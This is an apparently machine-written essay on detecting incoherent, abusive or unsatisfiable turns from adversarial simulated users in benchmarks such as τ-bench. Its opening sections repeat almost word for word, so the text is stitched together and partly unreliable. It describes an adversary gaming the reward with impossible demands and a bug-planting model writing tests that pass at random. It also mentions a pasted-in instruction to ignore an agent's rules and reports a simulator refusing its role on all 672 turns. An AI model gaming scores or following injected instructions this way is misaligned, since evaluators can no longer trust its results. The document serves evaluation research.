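# Detecting incoherent, abusive or unsatisfiable turns from adversarial simulated users

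## What makes a simulated user's turn invalid rather than merely difficult?

Companies deal with customers through AI agents, which are language models that chat with a person and use software tools to do things like look up an order, change a booking or issue a refund. Testing an unfinished agent on real customers is slow and risky, so developers often have a second language model play the customer. This simulated user writes the customer's side of the conversation turn by turn. It follows a hidden goal, a private instruction that sets out what the customer wants, knows and must not accept. The agent never sees that instruction and has to find out what the customer needs through the conversation.

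*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used version of this set-up, gives an agent a set of tools, a database and a written company policy, and has it converse with a simulated user. After the last turn, a program compares the database with the final state that annotators fixed in advance. The agent scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Such a simple comparison works only because Yao and colleagues wrote each hidden goal to allow just one correct final state.

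Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) argue in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* that simulated users are often too cooperative, and that tests against them can overestimate an agent's performance. One remedy is an adversarial simulated user, which developers optimise, by training or by searching over its prompts, to make the agent fail. The obvious reward is the negative of the agent's score, but that reward is just as high when the simulated user talks nonsense as when it finds a real weakness.

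### One booking, five turns

An invented booking makes this concrete. A traveller's hidden goal is to move a booking to 12 June, in economy, leaving after 11:00, for at most $120 extra. The airline has three economy flights that day: 08:10 for $40 extra, 13:40 for $95 and 17:20 for $150. Only the 13:40 meets every condition, so in the correct final database the traveller is on that flight. Five turns that the simulated user might send:

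| Turn | What the simulated user writes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | "12 the of of economy June because window after the the" | Invalid: incoherent |
| B | "You useless heap of junk. Pathetic. Everyone hates you." | Invalid: purely abusive |
| C | "It has to leave before 09:00", after insisting on a departure after 11:00 and never taking that back | Invalid: unsatisfiable, because it contradicts an earlier demand |
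| D | "I do need to leave after 11:00, please, and I can't go above $50 extra." | Invalid: unsatisfiable, because no such flight exists |
| E | "I've been waiting for bloody ages. It's K7PX2Q", after the agent asks for the booking number | Valid |

In D, the agent searches, finds nothing after 11:00 for $50 or less, tells the simulated user, and offers the 13:40 for $95. The simulated user declines and ends the conversation. The booking stays unchanged, so the database doesn't match the expected state and the agent scores 0 without having made a mistake. In C, the agent finds no flight if it tries to meet both demands. If it treats the newer demand as a change of mind, it books the 08:10, and the database is wrong again. In A and B, the agent never gets the details it needs if the simulated user continues the same way.

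The agent would show a real weakness if a long digression made it lose track of the price limit and book the 17:20. The simulated user would score the same for this as for D, but finding such a weakness takes a search, and exploiting it works only some of the time. Sharma and colleagues ran such a search, with a penalty for invalid conversations, against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on τ-bench's retail tasks, and the agent's success rate fell from 59% to 38%. Pressing a demand like D in every conversation would bring it to about zero with no search, and would work against any agent. Optimisation on the score alone should therefore favour D.

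### Where researchers have met this incentive before

The problem predates simulated customers. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained one program to lay out mazes and another to walk through them. They point out that a maze-builder rewarded only for the walker's failure has an incentive to put the goal out of reach. They therefore added a second walker and rewarded the builder for the gap between the two walkers' scores. Both walkers fail in an impossible maze, so the gap is zero and the builder gets no reward. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) describes the same problem for agents that learn to use web pages.

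With language models the failures look more like conversation. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both a challenger, which writes requests, and a solver, which answers them. The challenger received more reward the worse the solver did. They report that a penalty for drifting away from the original model's text kept the challenger from producing meaningless strings, but some runs still degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". In their example, it was the solver, not the challenger, that went wrong, by answering most requests in Python code whatever the question. I think the challenger's requests printed in the paper are closer to turn D.

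## What makes a simulated user's turn invalid rather than merely difficult?

Companies use AI agents to deal with customers. These agents are language models that chat with a person and use software tools to do things like look up an order, change a booking or issue a refund. Testing an unfinished agent on real customers is slow and risky, so developers often have a second language model play the customer. This simulated user writes the customer's side of the conversation turn by turn, based on a hidden goal, which is a private instruction that sets out what it wants, what it knows and what it must not accept. The agent never sees that instruction and has to find out what the customer needs through conversation.

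*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used version of this set-up, gives an agent a set of tools, a database and a written company policy, and has it converse with a simulated user. After the last turn, a program compares the database with the final state that annotators fixed in advance. The agent scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This all-or-nothing comparison can work because Yao and colleagues wrote each hidden goal so that only one final state could be right.

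Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, argue that simulated users are often too cooperative, and that tests against them can overestimate an agent's performance. One remedy is an adversarial simulated user, which developers optimise to make the agent fail, either by training it or by searching over its prompts. The obvious reward for it is the negative of the agent's score, but that reward is just as high when the simulated user makes the agent fail by talking nonsense as when it finds a real weakness.

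### One booking, five turns

An invented booking makes this concrete. A traveller's hidden goal is to move a booking to 12 June, in economy, leaving after 11:00, for at most $120 extra. The airline has three economy flights that day: 08:10 for $40 extra, 13:40 for $95 and 17:20 for $150. Only the 13:40 meets every condition, so in the correct final database the traveller is on that flight. Five turns that the simulated user might send:

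| Turn | What the simulated user writes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | "12 the of of economy June because window after the the" | Invalid: incoherent |
| B | "You useless heap of junk. Pathetic. Everyone hates you." | Invalid: purely abusive |
| C | "It has to leave before 09:00", after insisting on a departure after 11:00 and never taking that back | Invalid: unsatisfiable, because it contradicts an earlier demand |
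| D | "I do need to leave after 11:00, please, and I can't go above $50 extra." | Invalid: unsatisfiable, because no such flight exists |
| E | "I've been waiting for bloody ages. It's K7PX2Q", after the agent asks for the booking number | Valid |

In D, the agent searches, finds nothing after 11:00 for $50 or less, says so and offers the 13:40 for $95. The simulated user declines and ends the conversation. The booking stays unchanged, so the database doesn't match the expected state, and the agent scores 0 without having made a mistake. In C, an agent that tries to meet both demands finds no flight, while one that treats the newer demand as a change of mind books the 08:10, which also leaves the database wrong. If the simulated user keeps sending turns like A or B, the agent never gets the details it needs.

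A real weakness would be an agent losing track of the price limit after a long digression and booking the 17:20. The simulated user gets the same reward for causing this failure as for D, but such a weakness takes searching to find and works only some of the time. Sharma and colleagues searched for such weaknesses in Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on τ-bench's retail tasks, penalising invalid conversations, and the agent's success rate fell from 59% to 38%. Pressing a demand like D in every conversation would bring any agent's success rate to about zero with no search. Optimisation on the score alone should therefore favour D.

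### Where researchers have met this incentive before

The problem predates simulated customers. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained one program to build mazes and another to walk through them. They point out that a builder rewarded only for the walker's failure has an incentive to make the goal unreachable. They therefore added a second walker and rewarded the builder for the gap between the two walkers' scores. In an impossible maze both walkers fail, so the gap is zero and the builder earns nothing. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) describes the same problem for agents that learn to use web pages.

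With language models the failures look more like conversation. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both a challenger, which writes requests, and a solver, which answers them. The challenger's reward rose as the solver did worse. They report that a penalty for drifting away from the original model's text kept the challenger from producing meaningless strings, but some runs still degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". Their example concerns the solver rather than the challenger: it answered most requests in Python code, whatever the question.

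The challenger's printed requests are closer to turn D. After 500 training iterations, it generated a sensible question about Montessori classrooms. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank. That request is fluent, and no written reply can fulfil it. These few examples don't establish a trend, but a filter for garbled text would have passed all of them. *SCOPE* (2026) reports a different drift. Its challenger must write tasks about a given document, and without quality checks it fell back on generic tasks unrelated to the document.

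An adversary that is penalized when the agent never succeeds could still get a high reward without teaching the agent anything. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses this penalty in a game where one role plants software bugs and the other gets about eight attempts to fix each. The planter's reward rises as fewer attempts succeed, but it is penalized if none do, so its best target is a success rate of roughly 20%. An appendix shows how the planter could hit that target by writing a test that passes at random one time in five. In the airline example, the simulated user would insist on $50 in four conversations out of five and accept the 13:40 in the fifth. The argument is theoretical, and the paper says a planter with no awareness of its situation probably wouldn't find this strategy.

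Mazes, one-off questions and planted bugs are all quite different from customer conversations. Sharma and colleagues come closest to the case considered here, but they search over prompts to evaluate an agent and don't train the simulated user's weights. We can therefore only extrapolate from these studies how fast a simulated user under full adversarial training would drift towards turns like A to D, though the incentive to do so follows from how the reward is calculated.

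### What counts as invalid

A turn is invalid when it makes the agent's failure uninformative. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes an extreme case without an adversary. In the PersuadeGym environment, an agent tries to change a simulated person's mind and earns reward for any shift in stance. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played the person, it refused the role and returned nothing on all 672 turns. The environment filled in a stock sentence and left the stance unchanged, so every agent scored 0.00. *MIMESIS* treats those zeros as simulator failures, which is surely right, since no agent could have scored anything else.

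Three kinds of turn have this effect in an adversarial setting:

- An incoherent turn contains no request, answer or reaction that a reader could recover.
- A purely abusive turn contains hostility and nothing to act on.
- An unsatisfiable turn adds a demand which, together with the demands still standing, no available option or sequence of actions can meet.

A turn with any of these faults can also stray from the hidden goal. C and D both do, since the traveller's instruction sets the limit at $120 and contains nothing about an early start. Straying from the goal can also make a turn invalid on its own. If the traveller had asked for the 08:10 from the outset, the request would have been clear, polite and possible, but an agent that granted it would still have scored 0.

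### Difficult but valid

A turn is difficult but valid if a real user with the same goal might produce it and a competent agent can handle it. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated users around four such behaviours, drawn from marketing research and logs of real people talking to chatbots. Each behaviour resembles one kind of invalid turn, so comparing them helps to distinguish difficult turns from invalid ones.

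Their impatient users lose their temper when the agent reports a failure or takes too long, and "belligerent abuse" is one of the three forms this takes. Rudeness alone therefore doesn't make a turn invalid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini completed 90.7% of booking tasks with impatient users, compared with 92.7% with cooperative ones. Llama-3.1-70B fell further, from 62.6% to 47.5%, but this reflects a weakness in Llama rather than invalid turns, because the users still supplied everything the task required. Turn E is rude but valid in this way. Turn B is harder to classify than the table suggests. A real customer might well write it after three botched bookings, and an agent can recover from one such outburst if an answer follows, but the turn is invalid when it replaces the answer.

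Other simulated users send incomplete messages, some cut off mid-word. These can look as broken as A, but the simulator records what it has left out and sends it later. A third group drifts into small talk, which hurt the agents most, with an average drop of 29.1%.

Some users ask for something unavailable, such as a window seat on a train when the booking tool has no seat option. Shim and colleagues added requests like this to a goal that the agent could achieve, so a good agent declines the extra request and completes the rest. An opening bid of $50 would be valid for the same reason if the traveller then took the 13:40 for $95, but D is invalid because the traveller insists on $50.

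A refusal by the agent also doesn't prove that the user's turn was invalid. In some τ-bench tasks, the customer wants something that company policy forbids, and the agent gets full marks for refusing and leaving the database unchanged. The turn is a problem only when the user demands something different from the request that the scoring program assumes.

To exclude invalid conversations, Shim and colleagues had a language model check that each one conveyed the user's whole goal, and regenerated those that didn't. Sharma and colleagues apply a stricter test with several criteria, which frustrated or confused users still pass. They also exclude malicious users, who try to break the agent's security, for instance by pasting in instructions to ignore its rules. An agent that follows such instructions has failed in an informative way, but testing security requires a different adversary and a different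 idea of what a fair turn is.

### Faults that help the agent

Simulated users also make errors that help the agent. *EAU* (2026) lists leaked answers and departures from instructions among the known problems with training agents against simulated users. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how common such errors are by keeping one agent fixed and varying the simulated user across seven language models over 375 tasks. A language model judge graded the transcripts against written criteria, comparing each user's behaviour with its private instructions.

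The most common fault, with 480 cases, was premature disclosure, where the user breaks its instructions by giving information before the agent asks for it. Our traveller would do this by opening with the booking number.

Where users over-disclosed, the agent's pass rate was only about 4 percentage points lower on average, and in many comparisons it was higher. But in successful conversations with these users, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls, so it passed with less work. Departures from the goal were rarer (134 cases) and cut the pass rate by about 52 points. The simulated user breached its instructions in some way in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

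A simulated user that is rewarded for failures has little incentive to disclose information prematurely. Premature disclosure matters more for the cooperative simulators used as a baseline, where developers can miss it if they inspect only the failed conversations.

### How much a check reads

Checks that read a single turn can catch A and B but not C, which looks wrong only when compared with what the traveller said earlier. Catching D also requires either the hidden goal, which shows that the real limit is $120, or the list of flights, which shows that none fits.

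Other checks cover a whole conversation. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish real users' text from simulated users' text. Its input is everything the user wrote and the user's task, but none of the agent's replies. Such a check could in principle detect the contradiction in C and the wrong limit in D, but it could not confirm that E's booking number answered a question.

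A third option is to compare whole populations. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) computes statistics such as words per turn, turns per session and the share of turns that contain a question, for both simulated and real sessions. This can expose a fault that no single conversation shows. If half of simulated travellers swear but only one in fifty real travellers does, the simulator is unrealistic even though each conversation may be valid on its own. The comparison can't identify which conversations to discard.

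### Measuring a check

Four numbers measure how well a check works. Suppose people have labelled 100 turns, 20 as invalid and 80 as valid, and a check flags 16 of the invalid turns and 8 of the valid ones.

- Recall is the share of invalid turns that the check flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of valid turns that it flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged turns that really are invalid: 16 of 24, or 67%.
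- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two sets of labels after a correction for luck. The check and the people agree on 88 turns of 100. Random flagging at the same rates would give agreement on 65.6%, since 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.656. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Precision depends heavily on how common invalid turns are. If only 20 of 1,000 turns are invalid, the same check still catches 16 of them but also flags 98 valid turns, so precision drops to 14%. Invalid turns could be this rare in practice. With unoptimised simulated users, Sharma and colleagues' automated judge accepted between 86% and 100% of conversations at the first attempt, depending on the task and the agent.

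A judge's kappa also needs a human baseline, because people disagree about what is valid. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, two annotators labelled 100 conversations and agreed on the final verdict with a kappa of 0.84. The judge's kappa was 0.68 with one annotator and 0.84 with the other.

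## What do people find when they read a sample of the conversations?

Calculating a check's recall or false-positive rate requires some turns that people have labelled by hand. Someone who reads 100 conversations can also notice faults that nobody thought to write a filter for.

### How to run a review

A reader needs more than the transcript to catch a turn like D, and a valid turn can also look wrong without its background. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates bank customers who follow scripted conditions. In one script, the agent freezes three lost debit cards and the customer then reveals that one of them was in a jacket pocket. A reader who hasn't seen the script might mark this as a contradiction, but it's a deliberate test of whether the agent adapts.

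Each reader should therefore get the transcript, the agent's tool calls, the company policy, the hidden goal and the database as it stood at the start. A written rubric then asks the same questions about every user turn:

1. Can you tell what the user is requesting, answering or reacting to?
2. Does the turn fit the hidden goal and what the user has said so far?
3. Could some available option or sequence of actions meet all the demands still standing?
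4. If the turn is faulty, could a competent agent still have reached the correct final state?

The last question separates harmless slips from errors that prevent success. *PIPA* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated user that was told to change the topic after three agent messages but did so much later. An agent can easily recover from that. Another simulated user never asked for the extra carry-on bag its instructions called for, even when the agent offered further help. If the expected database includes the bag, no agent could have succeeded.

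Two people should label the sample independently, as Sharma and colleagues' annotators did, without seeing the agent's score or the results of any automatic check. Where they disagree, the rubric is often ambiguous and needs rewriting. It also helps to mix in unmarked conversations with real people, to find out how often real customers fail the rubric. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) did something similar in *CUEing User Simulators*, pooling real and simulated users' conversations and removing details of the test software and the survey that might have biased the reader.

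### What three audits found

Kim and colleagues read one conversation for each of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, and compared everything the customer wrote with its instructions. The customer departed from its instructions in 11 of the 50 conversations (22%). Some customers failed to follow up when the agent ignored a request, and others left out details or misread the instructions. One customer was supposed not to remember its reservation number. It told the agent so, but started making up numbers when the agent insisted on one.

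Kim and colleagues note that these departures didn't always make the agent fail, but they don't count how many did. The 22% therefore includes both departures that caused a failure and departures that didn't.

The rate was much lower in *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants that operate a phone. Its simulated user, played by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, speaks only when the assistant asks it something. The researchers read all 89 question-and-answer pairs that four assistants produced, and 86 passed. A reply passed if the user's profile or the task's hidden details supported every fact in it, and if it answered everything asked and nothing more. In two of the failures, the assistant asked an unnecessary question and the simulator, which had no prepared answer, improvised one. In the third, the simulated user volunteered a reservation time, a small case of premature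 disclosure.

Kantharuban and Mueller read only failed conversations, in three batches of 100, from a later version of τ-bench. For each conversation, a language model labelled the main cause of failure, and a researcher then reviewed the label and refined the categories. The researcher changed just one label in the final batch, and the model then labelled the remaining failures alone. The 99% agreement in that batch isn't comparable to agreement between two independent readers, because the researcher saw the model's label first.

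Three of their 16 categories cover errors by the simulated user: ending the conversation too early, abandoning the assigned identity or task, and other errors. In one conversation, the user wrote "yes" to authorise an exchange and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to carry it out. In another, the simulated customer of an online shop asked the agent to imitate a computer terminal and then to write a figure skater's biography.

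Kantharuban and Mueller attribute 21% of the labelled failures with real people to the user. The figure was 9% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with the benchmark's ordinary prompt, and 94% for USP, a simulator trained to reproduce the profiles of observed users. The agent completed 7% of tasks with USP, compared with 61% with people. Someone who saw only the agent's success rate could mistake USP for a very demanding customer. USP's developers were aiming for realism, but an adversarial simulated user that behaved this way would receive close to the maximum reward.

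### Real people as a yardstick

The human conversations come from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, three people per task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks against the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models made the agent's job easier than people did, partly because they gave more information up front and pushed back less.

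The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with humans. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor instruction-following rather than greater realism. Developers of adversarial simulators should be equally suspicious when success drops, and should read the failed conversations to find out whether the simulated customer was harder to serve or was malfunctioning.

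Real customers in the study were also blunter than the ones GPT-4o simulated. They wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and used polite words in 15%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. A reader used to simulated customers could easily mark a bare "No" as obstructive.

In one airline conversation, a real participant gave the wrong reservation number, rejected the booking that the agent found, and later answered with a flat "No" and "Wrong reservation". Kantharuban and Mueller print an exchange with matching wording as an example of simulator error, so their "simulator" was probably a person. Their reason for blaming the user still holds, since the agent was following explicit but incorrect instructions. A realistic turn can still be invalid, because if a real customer's mistake makes the task impossible, we learn nothing about the agent from the failure.

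Some participants also departed from their instructions. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one researcher checked 51 conversations by hand and rejected 11 (22%) for poor role-play or careless survey answers. Kim and colleagues' rate for GPT-4o is nearly the same, but the criteria differ, so the match is probably a coincidence.

### Why the rates differ

| Audit | What was checked | Share with a fault | What counted as a fault |
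|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 50 whole conversations | 22% | Any departure from instructions |
| Ning and colleagues | 89 single replies | 3.4% | Unsupported, withheld, extra or missing information |
| Kantharuban and Mueller, real people | Failed conversations | 21% | User was the main cause of failure |
| Zhou and colleagues, real people | 51 conversations with surveys | 22% | Poor role-play or careless survey answers |

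Much of the gap between 3.4% and 22% could arise because the first is a share of replies and the second is a share of conversations. If each reply independently had a 3.4% chance of a fault, a conversation with eight replies would have a 1 − 0.966⁸, or about 24%, chance of containing at least one.

Real people failed 39% of the tasks in Kantharuban and Mueller's data, so 21% of failures is only about 8% of all conversations. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and the ordinary prompt, 30% of conversations failed and the user caused 29% of those failures, or about 9% of all conversations. Both figures are well below Kim and colleagues' 22%, as one would expect if many departures from instructions are harmless.

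The audits also differ in model and domain. GPT-4o is older than Claude Sonnet 5, and its role was harder to simulate. An airline customer must keep track of several conditional instructions over a long exchange, while the phone user mostly looks up a fact and states it. No audit varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so their separate effects are unknown.

Developers built all of these simulators to follow instructions or imitate people, so a low fault rate here is only weak evidence that a simulator would have few faults after adversarial training.

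### What 100 conversations can rule out

If a share *p* of conversations is invalid, a random sample of *n* contains no invalid ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a defect affects 1% of conversations, someone who reads 100 at random has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no examples of it.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the defect rate when reviewers find no defects. For a sample of 100 conversations, setting (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3%. If the true rate were higher than that, a sample of 100 would contain no defects less than 5% of the time. Finding none is therefore still consistent with a rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations.

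To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a defect, a reviewer needs to read 299 conversations if it occurs in 1% of them and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every example. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of them, the chance of missing a 1% defect in a review of 100 conversations rises from 37% to 45%.

Small samples also give imprecise estimates of the fault rate when they do find faults. At 95% confidence, Kim and colleagues' 11 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 35%, and Ning and colleagues' 3 in 89 with a rate from about 1% to 9%. A difference of a few points between two simulators, each audited on 50 conversations, therefore means very little.

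### Which conversations to read

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the overall defect rate, but reviewers mostly read ordinary conversations. Other schemes find more defects for the same effort. None of these audits compared schemes, so the comparisons below are calculated from invented numbers.

Sampling only conversations with low agent reward can make invalid ones easier to find. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are invalid and that all 100 are among the 3,000 the agent fails. One failure in 30 is then invalid, and a random sample of 100 failures has only about a 3% chance of containing no invalid conversations, compared with 37% for a random sample of 100 from the full set. The advantage shrinks as the adversary improves and the agent fails more often. If the agent fails 9,000 conversations, only one failure in 90 is invalid and the chance of finding none rises to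 33%.

People who read only the failed conversations also miss faults that help the agent. And a score of zero doesn't mean the customer thought the conversation went badly. Zhou and colleagues' participants judged 70.6% of the zero-scored conversations successful.

If a text filter passes a conversation and a language-model judge flags it, at least one of them is wrong, so a human label is especially useful. But when both checks miss the same problem, they agree and nobody reads the conversation. Turn D could pass both if the judge is given only the transcript. Some of the conversations people read should therefore be ones that every check has passed.

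A defect found in 1% of conversations over a whole training run could be present in 10% of those from the last tenth and in none before it. A random sample of 100 conversations from the whole run would miss the defect 37% of the time, while a sample of 30 from the last tenth would miss it about 4% of the time. Sampling separately from each stage also shows when the behaviour began.

Targeted samples need reweighting to estimate the overall rate of invalid conversations. Suppose the agent fails 30% of conversations, and reviewers find 6 invalid conversations among 50 failures and 1 among 50 successes. The estimated overall rate is 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2% = 5%, which is lower than the 7% in the unweighted sample.

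### What reading costs, and what readers miss

Kim and colleagues say they needed human readers because a language-model judge missed many of the simulator's errors, yet they call human review "financially and logistically unsustainable". They don't report how long annotation took. If each reader takes five minutes per conversation, which is a guess, two readers need about 17 hours in total for 100 conversations and 50 hours for 299. Developers training a simulator would have to repeat this review at every stage they want to inspect.

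Researchers typically read a modest sample and then use a model to label the rest. Zhou and colleagues read 51 conversations before switching to a GPT-5 judge, which agreed with the author's labels with a kappa of 0.6. Kantharuban and Mueller read 300 before switching to a model.

Even careful readers can miss errors in a fluent conversation. In one of Kantharuban and Mueller's cases, a real participant was supposed to exchange earbuds for the cheapest suitable pair among the other items in the same order, which cost $232.49, but asked only for the cheapest pair with the right water resistance. The agent offered a $226.49 pair from the wider catalogue, the participant agreed, and the agent scored 0. The participant seems satisfied in the transcript, so a reader has to compare it with the hidden goal and look up the order to find the error. Kantharuban and Mueller blame the agent for choosing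 the same wrong pair in another conversation on this task, which is fair only if that user had said the replacement must come from the same order.

Reviewers can do some of this lookup work before any conversation starts. For each of Shi and colleagues' 97 banking tasks, two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks checked the expected final database and worked through at least one valid solution by hand. This establishes that the original goal is achievable. But an adversarial simulated user can add demands during the conversation, such as the traveller's $50 limit in turn D, and each of those needs a new lookup.

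The simulator can also change between reviews. Reviewers could have approved Kuba and colleagues' challenger at iteration 500, before the impossible submarine request appeared, and the solver would have kept training against it until the next review. A sudden drop in the agent's success rate, or a jump in the share of conversations that an automatic check flags, is a good reason to read a new sample early.

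## What can perplexity, repetition and toxicity filters catch?

Reviewers can read a few hundred conversations, but training produces far more. *MIMESIS* reports 512 simulated replies or conversations per training step for 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. Filters that check only the user's text take little enough compute to run on all of them, and they catch the most obvious failures.

### Empty, refused and out-of-role turns

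Some turns fail because the simulated user wrote nothing. Claude Opus 5's 672 refusals in PersuadeGym all had the stop reason "refusal" and no text, so one line of code could have caught them. *MIMESIS* replayed five of the refused requests in isolation and all five failed again, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered an identical request normally.

But the environment filled the gap with a stock sentence, "I'm having trouble understanding your argument right now", which is fluent and polite, so a filter run on the finished transcript would not flag it. The check has to run on the simulator's raw output, before the environment fills any gaps. Developers should rerun or discard an episode that fails the check instead of scoring it.

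These refusals happened during agent evaluation. In training, they would have wasted computation. *MIMESIS* trains its agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts each task eight times, and GRPO reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight score zero, none is above average and the agent learns nothing from the rewards.

Models also produce written refusals. A list of typical refusal sentences catches most of them, but the list has to be narrow because customers also write "I'm sorry, I can't do that".

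In other turns the simulator writes text but loses its role. It may offer help as if it were the agent, or describe its part instead of playing it. Early in training, 41% of MIMESIS-9B's conversations contained lines like "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". The researchers halved the reward for such conversations, and these lines largely disappeared within 50 steps.

### Repetition and length

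*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* describes three basic checks used to train a simulator called UserLM-2.0. The simulated user must not copy out its hidden goal, repeat one of its own earlier turns verbatim, or switch to the assistant's role. Code detects the two kinds of copying, and a language model judges whether the user has switched roles. A conversation that fails any check gets a reward of zero.

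USP, the simulator that served agents so badly in Kantharuban and Mueller's data, passes these checks in 46.1% of conversations, compared with 99.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But only 87.9% of conversations with real people pass. Some of these could fail because a customer who answers "Yes" to two questions has repeated a turn verbatim, so an exact-match rule should skip very short turns.

The rule should also match only exact wording. In the same study, 33.3% of real users' turns just restated information the user had already given, and a filter for repeated content would flag all of them.

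Loops within a single turn need other rules. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trains one model to attack another, checks each message for five signs of gibberish:

- More than 70% of the characters in a 50-character window are identical.
- The message imitates the system's own tags, which can confuse the program that separates the speakers.
- A word appears five or more times in a row, or several copies run together.
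- Fewer than 20% of the three-token sequences are distinct, in messages of more than 15 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one.
- A standard compression program shrinks the text to less than a fifth of its size.

Suppose our traveller writes "I need to change my flight" 20 times in one message. The 120 words form 118 three-word sequences, of which only 6 (5%) are distinct, so the message fails the repetition check. If the traveller instead sends the sentence once per turn for 20 turns, each turn passes, and the loop can be detected only by comparing each turn with earlier ones.

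Turn A is jumbled, but it passes all five rules because they only catch loops. It's too short for the three-token rule, no word appears five times in a row, and its 54 characters barely compress.

Length limits deal with padding. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a model that could make its attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text. The researchers reduced the reward for long attacks, but by no more than half, because rewards close to zero hurt training. For a simulated customer, a sensible limit is a length that few real customers exceed, allowing for people who paste in a whole email.

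### How perplexity finds garbled text

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text from left to right and assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a turn of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i | tokens before i))

Suppose the model assigns four tokens from turn D probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0025, so the perplexity is (1/0.0025)^(1/4), or about 4.5. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens each time. For four tokens from turn A, such as "economy June because window", the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.0005. Their product is 10⁻¹⁰, so the perplexity is about 316.

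Repetitive loops lower perplexity. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model assigns each token in the next repetition a probability close to 1. If that probability is 0.98, the perplexity of the repeated text is about 1.02. A perplexity filter therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The lower limit shouldn't apply to short turns, because it would flag polite stock phrases such as "Thank you for your help", which also have low perplexity.

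Rare text has high perplexity whether or not it makes sense, including typos, dialect spellings, product names and codes. The effect is strongest in short replies, which have little ordinary text to offset an unusual token. Suppose the booking number K7PX2Q splits into six tokens and the model gives each of 36 letters and digits an equal chance at every position. The code alone has a perplexity of 36. If the rest of turn E adds ten tokens with a perplexity of 5, the whole turn has a perplexity of about 10.5. An upper limit of 20 would pass turn E but flag a customer who sent only the code, and a limit of 10 would flag both. Zhou and colleagues found that real customers often reply in a few words, so false alarms of this kind could be common.

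### Which model, and how much context?

A perplexity score depends on the model that computes it. A model trained mostly on edited prose will assign typos and slang lower probabilities than one trained on chat logs, so a filter that uses it will flag more of them. Models also split text into tokens differently, so a threshold chosen for one doesn't carry over to another.

The scoring model must also stay fixed during training. If the simulator scores its own turns, their perplexity can stay low even as the text degenerates, because a model mostly produces text to which it assigns high probability.

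Including the earlier conversation in the scoring model's input removes many false alarms. A string of capitals and digits is much more probable after "What's your booking number?", as is a bare "No" after a yes-or-no question. The context also raises the perplexity of a fluent reply unrelated to the question.

Developers can add the hidden goal as well. If the goal contains the booking number, the number becomes easy to predict. A verbatim copy of the instructions also becomes easy to predict, so the check for copying has to stay. In turn D, "$50" is improbable when the instructions give a limit of $120, but averaging over the turn hides this. If the other 20 tokens have a perplexity of 5 and "50" gets a probability of 0.001, the perplexity of the whole turn rises only to 6.4. Looking at the least probable token would reveal the wrong price, but it would also flag unusual names and typos.

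### Gibberish penalties in training

Garbled text is a familiar problem in automated red teaming, where developers train a model by trial and error to write prompts that make another model misbehave. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) added a penalty to the reward, G(x) = −P(x is gibberish), using a public classifier to estimate the probability. The researchers found the penalty "easy to optimize", and most of the generated text was no longer gibberish. A text filter can therefore suppress garbled output, but a model trained against the filter also quickly learns to satisfy it.

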